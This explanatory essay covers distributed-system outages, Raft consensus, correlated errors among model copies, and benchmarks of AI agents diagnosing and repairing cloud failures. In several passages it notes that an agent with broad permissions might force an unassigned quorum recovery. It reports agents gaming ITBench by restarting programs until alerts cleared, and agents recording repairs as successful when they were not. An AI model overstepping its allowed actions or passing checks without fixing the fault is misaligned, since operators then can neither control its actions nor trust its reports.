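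The symptoms at first led Cloudflare's engineers to suspect an attack. Cloudflare was updating its database machine by machine, so every five minutes the query might run on an updated machine and produce a bad file, or on one not yet updated and produce a good file. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, also happened to go down at the same time. Engineers stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had distributed an earlier version of the file by 14:30.

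Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash. It gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also turned away real people. An operator who counted only error messages would have missed this.

A backlog of login attempts, together with retries, overwhelmed the dashboard from about 14:40 to 15:30, after the original fault was gone. Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. It later introduced Snapstone, a system that by default releases configuration gradually, monitors the effect and rolls back automatically.

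### Metastable failure

In all three outages, something stayed overloaded after engineers had dealt with the original cause. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for overload that sustains itself. A temporary shock pushes the system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the shock has passed.

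*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) illustrates this with a service that can answer 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. A background task temporarily reduces its capacity to 600, so 100 more requests arrive each second than the service can answer. After one minute, 6,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait ten seconds for its turn (6,000 ÷ 600 = 10).

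Suppose the clients give up after ten seconds and send the request again. Each request then arrives twice, and the load rises from 700 to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. The service runs at full capacity, mostly on requests whose senders have already given up. The queue keeps growing, so answers still arrive too late and the clients keep repeating their requests.

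Demand of 700 requests per second was safe before the shock but is too much after it. As long as each request arrives twice, the queue can shrink only if new demand falls below 500 a second. Engineers therefore have to turn users away, add a lot of capacity or stop the retries, even though the service's normal capacity appears to be enough.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a small service that could handle ten requests per second and normally received 9.5. Clients waited nine seconds for a reply before retrying, up to three times. The researchers doubled the load to about 20 requests per second for 200 seconds, then returned it to normal. Ten minutes later the queue still had not emptied. When they limited incoming requests to eight per second, it emptied quickly. The service got into trouble when the queue reached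 about 100 requests, which is consistent with the nine-second timeout, since 100 requests take ten seconds to answer.

Even a service with plenty of spare capacity can stay overloaded after a surge ends. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated service that received only half the load it could handle. After a ten-minute surge, it stayed stuck if its queue could hold 150 requests but recovered if the queue could hold only 35. The service handled ten requests per second, so a full queue meant a 15-second wait in the first case and a 3.5-second wait in the second, and clients gave up after five seconds. An operator or an agent might well enlarge the queue to stop the service from rejecting requests, which in this case would turn a temporary overload into a lasting one. The researchers, most of whom work at AWS, note that control-plane services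 are often central to such outages.

Metastable failures account for a significant share of the worst outages. Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports and found 22 cases at 11 organisations, including at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the cases. About 45% of the triggers were hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as bad configurations. These percentages are approximate because the researchers had to use their judgement where reports lacked detail.

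Operators often accept the risk because the alternative is expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache (a store of recent answers) that serves 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000. If somebody restarts the cache and it comes back empty, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. Restarting a cache looks like a minor repair, and an agent that has seen it help before could easily choose it.

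Like retries, a control loop can keep a failure going. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) describes an incident at a large gaming platform where this happened. A cluster manager was supposed to maintain a minimum number of active servers. If a server stopped sending heartbeats, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep.

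Some servers crashed, and the rest had to take over their work. The extra load made them miss heartbeats, and the manager put them to sleep too, before their replacements were awake. The replacements then had too few other servers to share the load with, so they missed heartbeats in turn. The number of active servers went up and down indefinitely, even after the crashed servers had recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected this in a model of the system by delaying the command to sleep. The delay must be longer than the time needed to wake a server plus the time the manager waits for a heartbeat. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. The researchers proved that the number of active servers then recovers, assuming the crashes eventually stop and servers resume their heartbeats as soon as enough of them are active.

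They argue that engineers rely too much on turning away load, which relieves the symptom. They think the underlying fault is a cycle in which each component's attempt to recover disturbs the next one, and that it is better to change the order in which the components act. For example, a server could answer new requests before retries. This is a good argument for designing systems differently, but engineers seldom have time to redesign anything during an outage. In over 55% of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied, engineers reduced the load directly.

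These failures are hard for an agent to handle because the usual repairs can make them worse. Restarting servers, moving traffic and replacing slow machines all put more load on the parts that still work. An agent that checks the error rate a minute later may also miss the damage, because a repair that starts a feedback loop can look successful at first.

### Why copies of one model are a special risk

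Operators commonly protect against a faulty controller by running a second one. On 20 October 2026, this safeguard failed at a Google data centre in the UK. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, were meant to start the generators if the building lost power. Staff had disconnected one of the building's two power feeds for repairs when a cable fault cut off the other.

According to Google Cloud (2026), both controllers ran the same logic and used the same sensors. The sensors measured voltage on the utility's side of B's open switch, where the line was still live. Both controllers therefore registered the building as powered, and neither started the generators. The batteries ran out after about seven minutes. When staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, the control system blocked them because of the same reading. Traffic moved to the neighbouring zones and overloaded them,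 and the disruption lasted more than six hours. The standby controller would have helped if the active one had broken down, but it could not correct a mistake built into both.

Suppose an operator has three controllers, each of which makes the wrong decision in 1% of cases, and acts only if all three agree. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in a million. If they share a model and its inputs, they may all be wrong together in up to 1% of cases, which would be no safer than using one controller.

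Majority voting has the same weakness. If each of three voters is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in about three cases in 10,000 (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003). If they share all their errors, the majority is wrong in one case in a hundred.

Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between, because two runs of the same model can give different answers. But even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose a tenth of each controller's errors come from a cause that affects all three. All three would then be wrong in at least 0.1% of cases, a thousand times as often as if their errors were independent.

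These percentages are illustrative. An operator would have to measure the overlap on its own incidents, and it may be large for some faults. Three copies of Claude looking at the graph that repeatedly misled it at Anthropic would probably all ask for more servers, and their agreement would make the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

Conventional controllers also run as identical copies, as Google's Service Control did in every region, but a language model can do a wider range of jobs. One model might diagnose an outage, choose the repair, review the choice and check the result. These steps may not be independent safeguards, because the agent that reviews a repair may misread the evidence in the same way as the agent that proposed it. Engineers who find a flaw in a fixed rule can also correct it in every copy, whereas a correction to a model, like Palcuie's note to Claude, may cover only one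 case.

A model also makes some of the other routes more likely. If every agent in a company uses the same model, replacing it with a new version changes them all at once, unless the company does so gradually. If many agents respond to the same outage, they may all move traffic to the same healthy region and overload it.

Operators could probably reduce the overlap in errors by using models from different companies. The errors still would not be independent, because the companies train their models on much of the same text and the agents might be reading the same misleading graph. Giving the agents different evidence may help more than using different models. Google, for example, reconfigured its generator controllers to check whether the switch is open instead of relying on voltage alone.

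## Why consensus and failover depend on fixed rules

Copies of one model that vote on a repair can all be wrong at once. Machines in a consensus group, by contrast, vote to ensure that the group makes only one decision, whether or not it is a good one. A slow database leader makes users wait, but if there are two leaders, each may accept changes that the other never receives. After this failure, called split brain, someone may have to work out by hand which version of a customer's order is right.

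Raft, the protocol behind etcd, prevents this with a short set of rules. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014) set out these rules in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, with ease of understanding as their main aim. Each rule relies on the others, so a model that overrides one can undo the protection that all the others provide.

### Electing a leader

Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each term begins with an election. Every machine stores the current term number and includes it in its messages. Normally one machine leads and the rest follow. A follower that receives no heartbeat for a set time, the election timeout, becomes a candidate. It raises its term number by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each machine has one vote per term and gives it to the first qualified candidate that asks. A candidate becomes leader if it wins votes from a majority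 of the whole group. Any two majorities share at least one machine, which can vote only once per term, so a term can't have two leaders.

A leader from an earlier term may still be running. Suppose the leader of term 7 loses its connection and the other machines elect a new one for term 8. When the old leader reconnects and sends an instruction marked 7, the others reject it and reply with the higher number, and the old leader steps down. This is a form of fencing, which blocks a former leader from making changes. A disk or database outside the group needs its own fence. It can store the highest term it has received and reject commands with a lower one, or the operator can cut the old leader's power before the new one starts. AWS's DNS records lacked such a fence in October 2025, so a delayed Enactor could overwrite a newer plan with an old one.

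If several followers time out at the same moment, they may split the votes so that none of them wins. Each machine therefore picks its timeout at random, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds. Ongaro and Ousterhout tested this by repeatedly crashing the leader of a group of five machines. Without randomness, the group consistently took more than ten seconds to replace the leader. Adding 5 milliseconds of randomness cut the median time to 287 milliseconds. Randomness is safe here because the data stay correct whichever qualified machine wins.

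### Committing an entry

The leader adds each client command to its log as an entry with a position and a term number, then sends the entry to the followers. Once a majority has stored the entry, it is committed, and the leader applies it and answers the client. Each message to the followers also includes the position and term of the preceding entry. A follower rejects the new entry if its log lacks the preceding one. The leader then finds the last point where the two logs agree and replaces everything after it in the follower's log.

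This replacement would destroy data if a new leader lacked a committed entry. In Raft, a machine therefore refuses its vote to any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The more up-to-date log is the one whose last entry has the later term, or the longer one if the terms are equal.

Suppose three of five machines, A, B and C, have stored an entry, and A then crashes. D, which lacks the entry, asks for votes. B and C refuse, so D can get at most two votes, its own and E's, which is one short of a majority. Only B or C can win, and both have the entry.

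When deciding whether an entry is committed, a Raft leader counts copies only for entries from its own term. Once one of those is committed, everything before it is too. The rule is needed because a later leader can overwrite an older entry even after a majority has stored it. Suppose A, one of five machines, leads in term 2, copies an entry to B and crashes. E wins term 3 with the votes of C and D, stores a different entry at the same position on its own disk only, and crashes too. A comes back, wins term 4 and copies its old entry to C, so three machines now have it. If A crashes again, E can still win the votes of B, C and D, because its last entry is from term 3 and theirs are older. E would then overwrite A's entry. An engineer or a model that found an entry on three of the five machines could easily conclude that it was safe.

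Together the rules guarantee five properties:

- A term has at most one leader.
- A leader only adds to its own log and never overwrites or deletes entries in it.
- If two logs have an entry with the same position and term, they are identical up to that point.
- Every later leader has all the entries that earlier leaders committed.
- If one machine has applied an entry at some position, no other machine ever applies a different entry there.

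These guarantees apply to the published protocol, but the testing company Antithesis reports errors in programs that implement it in *finding bugs in raft implementations*.

Other rules can provide the same protection. *Paxos vs Raft* (Howard and Mortier, 2020) compares Raft with Paxos, an older protocol that many production systems use. In the version of Paxos the paper describes, a candidate with an outdated log can become leader, but it must first collect the missing entries from the machines that vote for it. Both designs are safe, but if Raft machines adopted the more lenient voting rule without the collection step, a new leader could overwrite committed entries. A language model could make this mistake if it relaxed a rule because another system works without it.

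### Changing the membership

Majority voting works only if the machines agree on who belongs to the group. Suppose an operator expands a group from A, B and C to five machines by adding D and E. The machines can't all switch to the new list at the same instant. For a moment, A and B may still use the old list, which requires two votes to win, while C, D and E use the new one, which requires three. Each side could then elect its own leader for the same term.

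Raft avoids this with a transitional stage called joint consensus. During this stage, every election and every new entry needs a majority of the old list and a majority of the new one. New machines first join without a vote, so they can copy the log before the group depends on them.

GitHub (2020), which hosts software projects, reported a similar failure in ZooKeeper, another coordination service. During a routine upgrade, it added new machines too quickly, and they elected a second leader and formed a second cluster when there should have been only one. The incident disrupted several services for 2 hours and 32 minutes. The speed that caused this fault is also part of the appeal of using an agent to replace machines in a cluster.

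### Why a timeout may be wrong

Raft's five properties are about safety. Liveness in Raft means the group eventually elects a leader and commits new entries. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic consensus algorithm is guaranteed to finish if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may fail. Lecture slides from Duke University present this result as a trade-off between safety and liveness.

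A machine can't distinguish a crashed peer from one whose message is late. It may wait forever for the message, but if it goes ahead, the message may arrive later and contradict what it has done. Raft therefore guarantees safety at all times, but liveness only when the network behaves reasonably well. A server that times out guesses that the leader has failed and starts an election. If the guess is wrong, the election wastes time but leaves committed data intact, because the candidate still needs a majority and an up-to-date log to win.

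Not every election method has this protection. Teaching notes from Rutgers University describe the Bully algorithm, which declares a machine dead when it exceeds a timeout, so it can elect the wrong leader when the old one is only slow. It also offers no guarantees if the network splits.

Raft works smoothly only when the election timeout is much longer than a round of messages, which takes roughly 0.5 to 20 milliseconds, and much shorter than the time between crashes, which is usually months. Larisch, Halley and Leite report in *Introducing Meerkat* that Cloudflare's engineers have found timeouts especially hard to tune across data centres worldwide because delays vary so much. Short timeouts led to constant elections, and long ones left the group without a leader for longer after a real failure. A model might well predict delays better than a fixed setting does, but its predictions about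 messages that have not arrived could still be wrong, so Raft's other rules would have to protect the data when they were.

### Where a model could take part

Raft's use of random timeouts suggests a test for which decisions a language model can make. If a decision could be made at random without endangering the data, a model can make it too, and may well do better. But a model could give the group two leaders or erase a committed entry in any decision where a random choice could.

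| Job given to a model | What a bad choice can cause |
|---|---|
| Tuning the election timeout | Needless elections, or a slow recovery |
| Suggesting a preferred leader | A slow leader, or a delayed handover |
| Proposing a new member through the protocol | A group that loses its majority and stops |
| Counting votes, or waiving the rule on up-to-date logs | Two leaders, or the loss of committed entries |
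| Skipping the fencing of a former leader | Conflicting writes from the old leader and the new one |
| Forcing a minority to form a new cluster | Two diverging sets of data |

A preferred leader still has to win an election under the normal rules, so a poor suggestion causes delay at worst. Delay can be harmful, but operators can usually end it by undoing the setting, whereas divergent data remain even after someone corrects the mistake that caused them.

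The last job in the table is the most tempting one during an outage. Suppose A is the leader in term 7 when a network fault separates A and B from C, D and E. C, D and E elect C for term 8 and carry on. A can still add entries to its log, but it can't commit them with only two copies out of five, so it never confirms them to a client. When the network recovers, A receives the higher term number and steps down. C then replaces A's unconfirmed entries, so no client loses a confirmed change.

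Now suppose that an agent manages A and B. It finds three machines that don't respond, a cluster that rejects writes, and a runbook for restarting the remaining two machines as a new cluster. The procedure reduces the member list to A and B, which lowers the quorum from three to two and lets A commit again. Errors on this side stop, so the agent may record a successful repair.

But C's cluster never stopped, and its records list one customer database as accepting writes. A's side can't reach that database, so the automation there promotes the standby. Orders now go into both databases. When the network recovers, the two clusters have confirmed different entries for the same positions in the log, and Raft has no rule for merging them.

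If a fire had destroyed C, D and E, the same procedure might have been right, although some data could still be missing, because a committed entry needs only three copies and all three may have been on the lost machines. A fire and a network fault look identical from A and B. According to MIT's *raft faq*, a system could safely continue with a minority if its machines could learn which others were dead and which were only unreachable. An agent can't learn this from the logs on A and B, so it needs outside evidence, such as confirmation that the other three machines have no power. If they are running, somebody has to fence them first, for example by switching them off.

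Language models are also too slow to take part in the election itself. In Ongaro and Ousterhout's tests, the leader sent heartbeats at half the minimum election timeout, or every 75 milliseconds for a timeout of 150. Google's AI Alert has about two minutes to investigate, which is as long as 400 timeouts of 300 milliseconds. The Kiro team's agent takes a median of 13.6 minutes. Those times cover whole investigations, and a model can give a one-word answer much faster, but even one second is longer than three 300-millisecond timeouts. The group would accept no writes while an election waited for the answer. A model that reviews the timeout settings once a week would not cause this delay.

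### Two outages in which the rules worked

Fixed rules can be correct and still produce a bad result. The *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes an outage that began when maintenance cut the link between GitHub's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. GitHub used a program called Orchestrator to switch its MySQL databases to a new leader when the old one failed. Copies of Orchestrator used Raft to reach agreement, and the copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a quorum and made West Coast databases the new leaders.

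Raft ensured the copies of Orchestrator agreed on one decision, but it did not cover the contents of the databases. The East Coast databases had accepted several seconds of writes that they had not yet copied to the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest clusters. When the link returned, GitHub's applications began writing to the West Coast. Each side now had data that the other lacked, so engineers could not safely switch back. Raft prevents a server with an outdated log from becoming leader, but no equivalent rule applied to these databases.

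By the time the engineers understood the situation, the West Coast databases had accepted nearly 40 minutes of writes. The engineers decided to keep those writes and accept a longer outage, even though many applications in the east could not cope with cross-country delays. Restoring several terabytes from backups took hours. The service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the network fault. GitHub concluded that Orchestrator had "behaved as configured", and planned to reconfigure it so that it would no longer promote a database in another region.

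A network switch at Cloudflare partly failed on 2 November 2020 and recovered by itself after six minutes. *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, by Lianza and Snook, describes how the failure affected a three-machine etcd cluster. Machine 1 could no longer reach the leader, machine 3, but machine 2 could reach both. Machine 1 therefore kept starting elections, and machine 2 kept voting for machine 3. Each election blocked writes, so the cluster was effectively read-only until the switch recovered.

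Cloudflare's database automation relied on etcd. Two database clusters had healthy leaders but could not record this in etcd, so the automation promoted a standby in each. The promotions lost no data, but a defect meant that every other copy had to be rebuilt afterward. One of the databases handled logins and depended on a copy to answer many of its reads. Without that copy, the new leader was overloaded. The disruption lasted 6 hours and 33 minutes, and at times a quarter of requests to Cloudflare's API failed.

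Lianza and Snook at first called the switch failure a Byzantine fault, in which a component gives others false or conflicting information. They later accepted other specialists' correction that it was an omission fault, because messages had gone missing but no machine had sent false ones. Raft's safety rules held throughout, but liveness failed even though machines 2 and 3 were a majority and could communicate the whole time.

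Engineers have mostly answered such failures with better fixed rules. Apache's *KIP 996*, a proposal for the data-streaming system Kafka, adds a preliminary vote in which a machine finds out whether it could win before it starts a real election. Machine 2 would probably have turned machine 1 down in that vote, because machine 2 was still receiving heartbeats from the leader. Cloudflare is also developing Meerkat, a consensus service that doesn't need a leader to make progress. In trials that Larisch and colleagues ran with up to 50 copies around the world, leaders constantly failed but errors didn't rise. Meerkat contains no language model, and it was still experimental when they described it in July 2026.

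Both companies' automation lacked context that an agent might have had. Orchestrator had no information that GitHub's applications could not work across the country, and Cloudflare's automation did not account for the long rebuild. An agent that had read the design documents might have warned about either problem weeks earlier. It would have had far less time during the outages, because GitHub's network fault lasted 43 seconds and Cloudflare's automation promoted the standbys about a minute after the etcd errors began. Cloudflare has since made promotion less hasty for at least one database. A longer wait gives a person or a model time to judge the situation, but it also makes users wait longer when the leader really has failed.

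### Why every copy must compute the same result

In a replicated state machine, Raft gives every machine the same commands in the same order, but the machines end up with the same data only if each command has the same effect on all of them. "Set the time limit to five seconds" meets this condition, but "Ask the model which server to drain" does not, because one machine might record server 3 and another server 8. Raft would not detect the difference because it compares log entries, not their results. After the next failover, the new leader would continue from a different record of which servers were in use.

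Even with a model's temperature set to zero, its answers to the same request can vary. Temperature controls the randomness in the choice of words, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

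The cause is how computers round numbers. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1. A model's server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its additions. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The differences are usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

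The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon built on the method in SGLang, a widely available program for running models.

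Models still need the same hardware and software versions to give identical answers. Operators normally upgrade a consensus group one machine at a time to keep it running, so its machines would run different versions during every upgrade. Thinking Machines Lab's method is more useful for replaying an agent's decision after an incident than for running a separate model on every machine.

The standard remedy is to run the model once and put its answer in the log. One machine queries the model about which server to drain, and the group commits the entry "drain server 3". Every copy then applies that entry without running the model. Engineers treat clock readings and random numbers the same way.

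The group has to commit the model's answer before anything acts on it. If the machine that ran the model crashes before the commit, its successor may run the model again and get a different answer, which is harmless as long as nothing has acted on the first one. A crash just after the action can also lead the successor to repeat it. Repeating the action is harmless if it drains server 3, but if it adds a server, the repeat adds an extra one.

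Replication also copies wrong answers as accurately as right ones, and an answer that was right when the model began may be out of date when it finishes. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) addresses the second problem with a fixed check. A server records which version of each shared document an agent has read. If one of those documents changes before the agent saves its work, the server rejects the save and the agent has to read the new version. In a test with agents planning data systems, 590 of 639 saves were based on inconsistent versions without the check, compared with none of 638 with it.

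The check could not make the agents agree on the content. When several agents wrote to the same document, a grading model detected contradictions in every run with the check and in 85.6% of runs without it. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other.

### Whether models that vote reach consensus

Some designers hope to get reliability by using many models instead of one. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) split a job into small tasks, give each task to several models and take the most common answer. They work at Lyzr, which sells agents. By their calculation, if each model is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of five is wrong in only 0.11% of cases. This calculation again assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is doubtful.

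Patel and colleagues also use a result from consensus research. A group needs 2*f* + 1 members to survive *f* crashed machines and 3*f* + 1 to survive *f* Byzantine machines, so surviving a single fault takes three members if it is a crash and four if it is Byzantine. They treat a model's wrong answer as a crash because the model isn't malicious, so they use the smaller group.

A model that gives a wrong answer isn't comparable to a crashed machine, because the model still votes while the crashed machine sends nothing. *Byzantine Failure*, from the developers of the distributed database TiKV, lists spreading incorrect information among Byzantine faults and notes that etcd and Kafka don't tolerate them. In Raft, a machine that wrongly reported storing an entry, even by accident, could cause the group to lose committed data.

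Three models can be enough to outvote one error if a reliable program puts the same question to all three and counts the answers. Byzantine protocols need a fourth machine to tolerate one faulty machine because they have no trusted counter, and the faulty machine may send different answers to different peers.

Relying on a counter to tally the models' votes moves the consensus problem to the counter. If it runs on one machine, that machine can fail. If it runs on three, they must agree on the result, and two counters that query the models separately may get different winners. The operator still needs Raft or a similar protocol to keep the counters in agreement. Voting also assumes that the task has a single correct answer. Patel and colleagues require this for their design, which they tested on work such as processing financial documents. But when a leader goes silent, there may be no way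 to verify at the time whether a standby should replace it.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) use other models to score the answers, without a leader. They tested this with sabotaged evaluators that gave full marks to bad answers and zero to good ones. The weakness of such a design is that the result depends on the evaluators as well as the models that answer.

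*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) also tested whether models can reach agreement by themselves. Each agent received a starting number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of those numbers within 50 rounds of messages. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular number. If every message arrives, a fixed rule solves this in one round by having every agent announce its number and adopt the lowest. The models reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs with no saboteurs.

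The larger of two Qwen models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Merely mentioning that saboteurs might exist reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failures were timeouts, which are a loss of liveness, and the groups seldom settled on an invalid result.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, added a fixed filter to a similar game. Fifteen cooperative agents had to agree while a few saboteurs tried to prevent agreement. Before each agent received the proposals, the filter sorted them and removed as many of the highest and lowest as there were saboteurs. With two saboteurs and a medium temperature, agreement rose from 10% of runs to 100%. These rates come from only ten runs per setting, and the saboteurs proposed extreme numbers, which the filter could easily remove. But in another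 test, without saboteurs, the filter also raised agreement, from 60% to 100%.

Both experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best models of 2026 are far stronger and would probably agree on a number much more often. But a higher success rate would still describe only the tested cases, while Raft's safety rules cover every order in which messages may arrive, as long as machines follow the protocol and keep their stored data.

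None of the operators discussed so far reports using a language model to elect leaders or restore a lost quorum in production. This is weak evidence that nobody does it, because the accounts cover few companies and include only what those companies chose to publish. An agent with broad permissions could also force a quorum recovery that nobody assigned to it, if a runbook contains the command and nothing blocks it.

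## How well models diagnose and repair failures in tests

An operator deciding whether to let an agent act without approval needs to know how often it would choose the right action. Production records seldom show this, as Haria's team found at Google. Researchers therefore build a working copy of an online service, break it on purpose and ask an agent to repair it. Because they know what fault they caused, they can grade the agent's diagnosis. They can also measure whether users' requests succeed again after the repair. They call a standard set of such tasks a benchmark.

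An agent may diagnose a fault correctly but fail to repair it, or repair single faults well but fail to keep a system running when new faults keep arriving. Recent benchmarks measure these abilities separately. The best agents diagnosed or repaired roughly three quarters of single faults, but when dozens of faults overlapped, agents repaired almost none in time.

### Single faults on a live cluster

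*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems on live Kubernetes clusters. The clusters run demonstration applications, such as a hotel-booking service, under simulated traffic, and the faults range from wrong settings to failing disks. An agent has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis, repair the system and report that it has finished.

A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the fault began rather than one the fault only affected. Seven of the nine answers must be yes. A human expert independently graded 100 diagnoses and agreed with the model on 95. A conventional program grades the repair by checking that the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

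The researchers tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Stratus, a research agent for operations, which can undo a failed repair and try again. Each agent attempted every problem three times on a quiet system and three times on a noisy one, which had brief, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves. The table gives the figure for the quiet system first, then the noisy one.

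| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

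On a quiet system, Stratus both diagnosed and repaired failures twice as often with Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested, so the absolute success rates probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

Noise lowered the rate of correct diagnoses for every pair, by about ten percentage points for three of the four. Production systems always have some noise, so the figures with noise are the better guide. Clark and colleagues found that the agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In one problem, a website's front end had lost a setting it needed, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end. Stratus noticed that another program had little memory and blamed that, while Claude Code blamed the monitoring tools.

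Sometimes an agent found the right evidence and dismissed it. In one problem, a program kept crashing because someone had changed the password of the database it relied on. During one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still blamed a lack of memory.

Longer investigations don't necessarily improve diagnosis. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark developed with IBM, tests only diagnosis. In the results posted on Hugging Face, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per problem and scored 30%, while Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37% at about a sixteenth of the cost. The scoring penalises an agent for naming causes besides the true one, and a long investigation gives it more chances to do so.

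Cost matters because an operator may want an investigation for every alert. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, trained its own model, Scout, for this purpose. According to *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026), the company designed Scout to be cheap to run so that it can examine alerts more often and before an engineer starts work. Scout is meant to narrow down the likely cause, the part of incident response where agents do comparatively well.

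### Unfamiliar failures

Clark and colleagues took 34 of their problems from older benchmarks and modelled another 43 on similar failures. The remaining 13 are new kinds of failure, including disk faults and metastable failures, in which an overload sustains itself. On a quiet system, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the older problems but only 28.2% of the new kinds. The corresponding rates were 63.7% and 17.9% for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, and 57.8% and 15.4% for Codex.

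However, thirteen problems is a small sample. Claude Code's 28.2% means 11 successes in 39 runs, three per problem. With noise it succeeded in 19 of 39, or 48.7%, only slightly below its 52.0% on the older problems. Noise is unlikely to have helped it, so chance probably explains much of the difference between its results with and without noise. The evidence of a drop on the new kinds of problem is stronger for Codex and for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, since both did far worse on them than on the older problems, with and without noise.

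In one problem, a disk intermittently returned errors and the databases that relied on it crashed. Three agents each tried the problem three times on a quiet system, and none identified a hardware fault or suggested a disk check, which an engineer would normally run. They blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's failure to handle the error.

The metastable problems combine a visible fault, such as a setting that makes programs retry too often, with a hidden limit on processor power or memory. Agents reliably found the bad setting but almost never the limit, which produces no error message. None worked out how the two interacted. In one run, a wrong setting made programs spend too much time clearing unused memory. The agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services, concluded that a network rule was causing it, and proposed fixes for a rule that did not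 exist.

### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

Agents sometimes repaired a failure they had misunderstood. Depending on the agent, the model and the noise, mitigation succeeded after 22% to 62% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 68% to 89% of correct ones. For Claude Code on a quiet system, the figures work out roughly as follows for every 100 attempts:

- It diagnosed and repaired 61.
- It diagnosed 12 correctly but did not repair them.
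- It misdiagnosed 15 but repaired them anyway.
- It failed at both in 12.

In some of the lucky repairs, the agent applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom. In others, it detected that the failure persisted and tried something else. On a quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

There is a good case for accepting such repairs, because users benefit as soon as the service works. Mace therefore recommends ending the harm first and investigating later. A rollback can remove a bad release even if nobody knows which line of code was wrong.

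But every failed attempt changes a production system, and some changes may remain after the outage. A restart can hide a fault that later returns. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an older benchmark, an agent could "solve" eight of 18 repair problems by restarting programs in a loop until the alert cleared, without fixing the defect.

Repairing a failure without diagnosing it therefore seems good enough when the action is small and easy to undo, and somebody looks for the cause afterwards. It isn't good enough when different causes produce the same symptoms but call for opposite actions, as when a cluster loses most of its machines to either a fire or a network fault.

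A model can also reach a correct diagnosis by luck. According to *DataTrace* (2026), the benchmark OpenRCA 2.0 checks the reasoning behind a diagnosis as well as the answer, and its developers found that many correct answers lacked support in the evidence. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Cloud-OpsBench, where accuracy in naming the root cause was 76% but the "evidence-closure rate" was only 38%. An agent that guesses correctly in a test may guess wrongly in production if conditions differ slightly, so a score for the answer alone probably overstates how far an operator can rely on the agent.

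### The gap between diagnosis and repair

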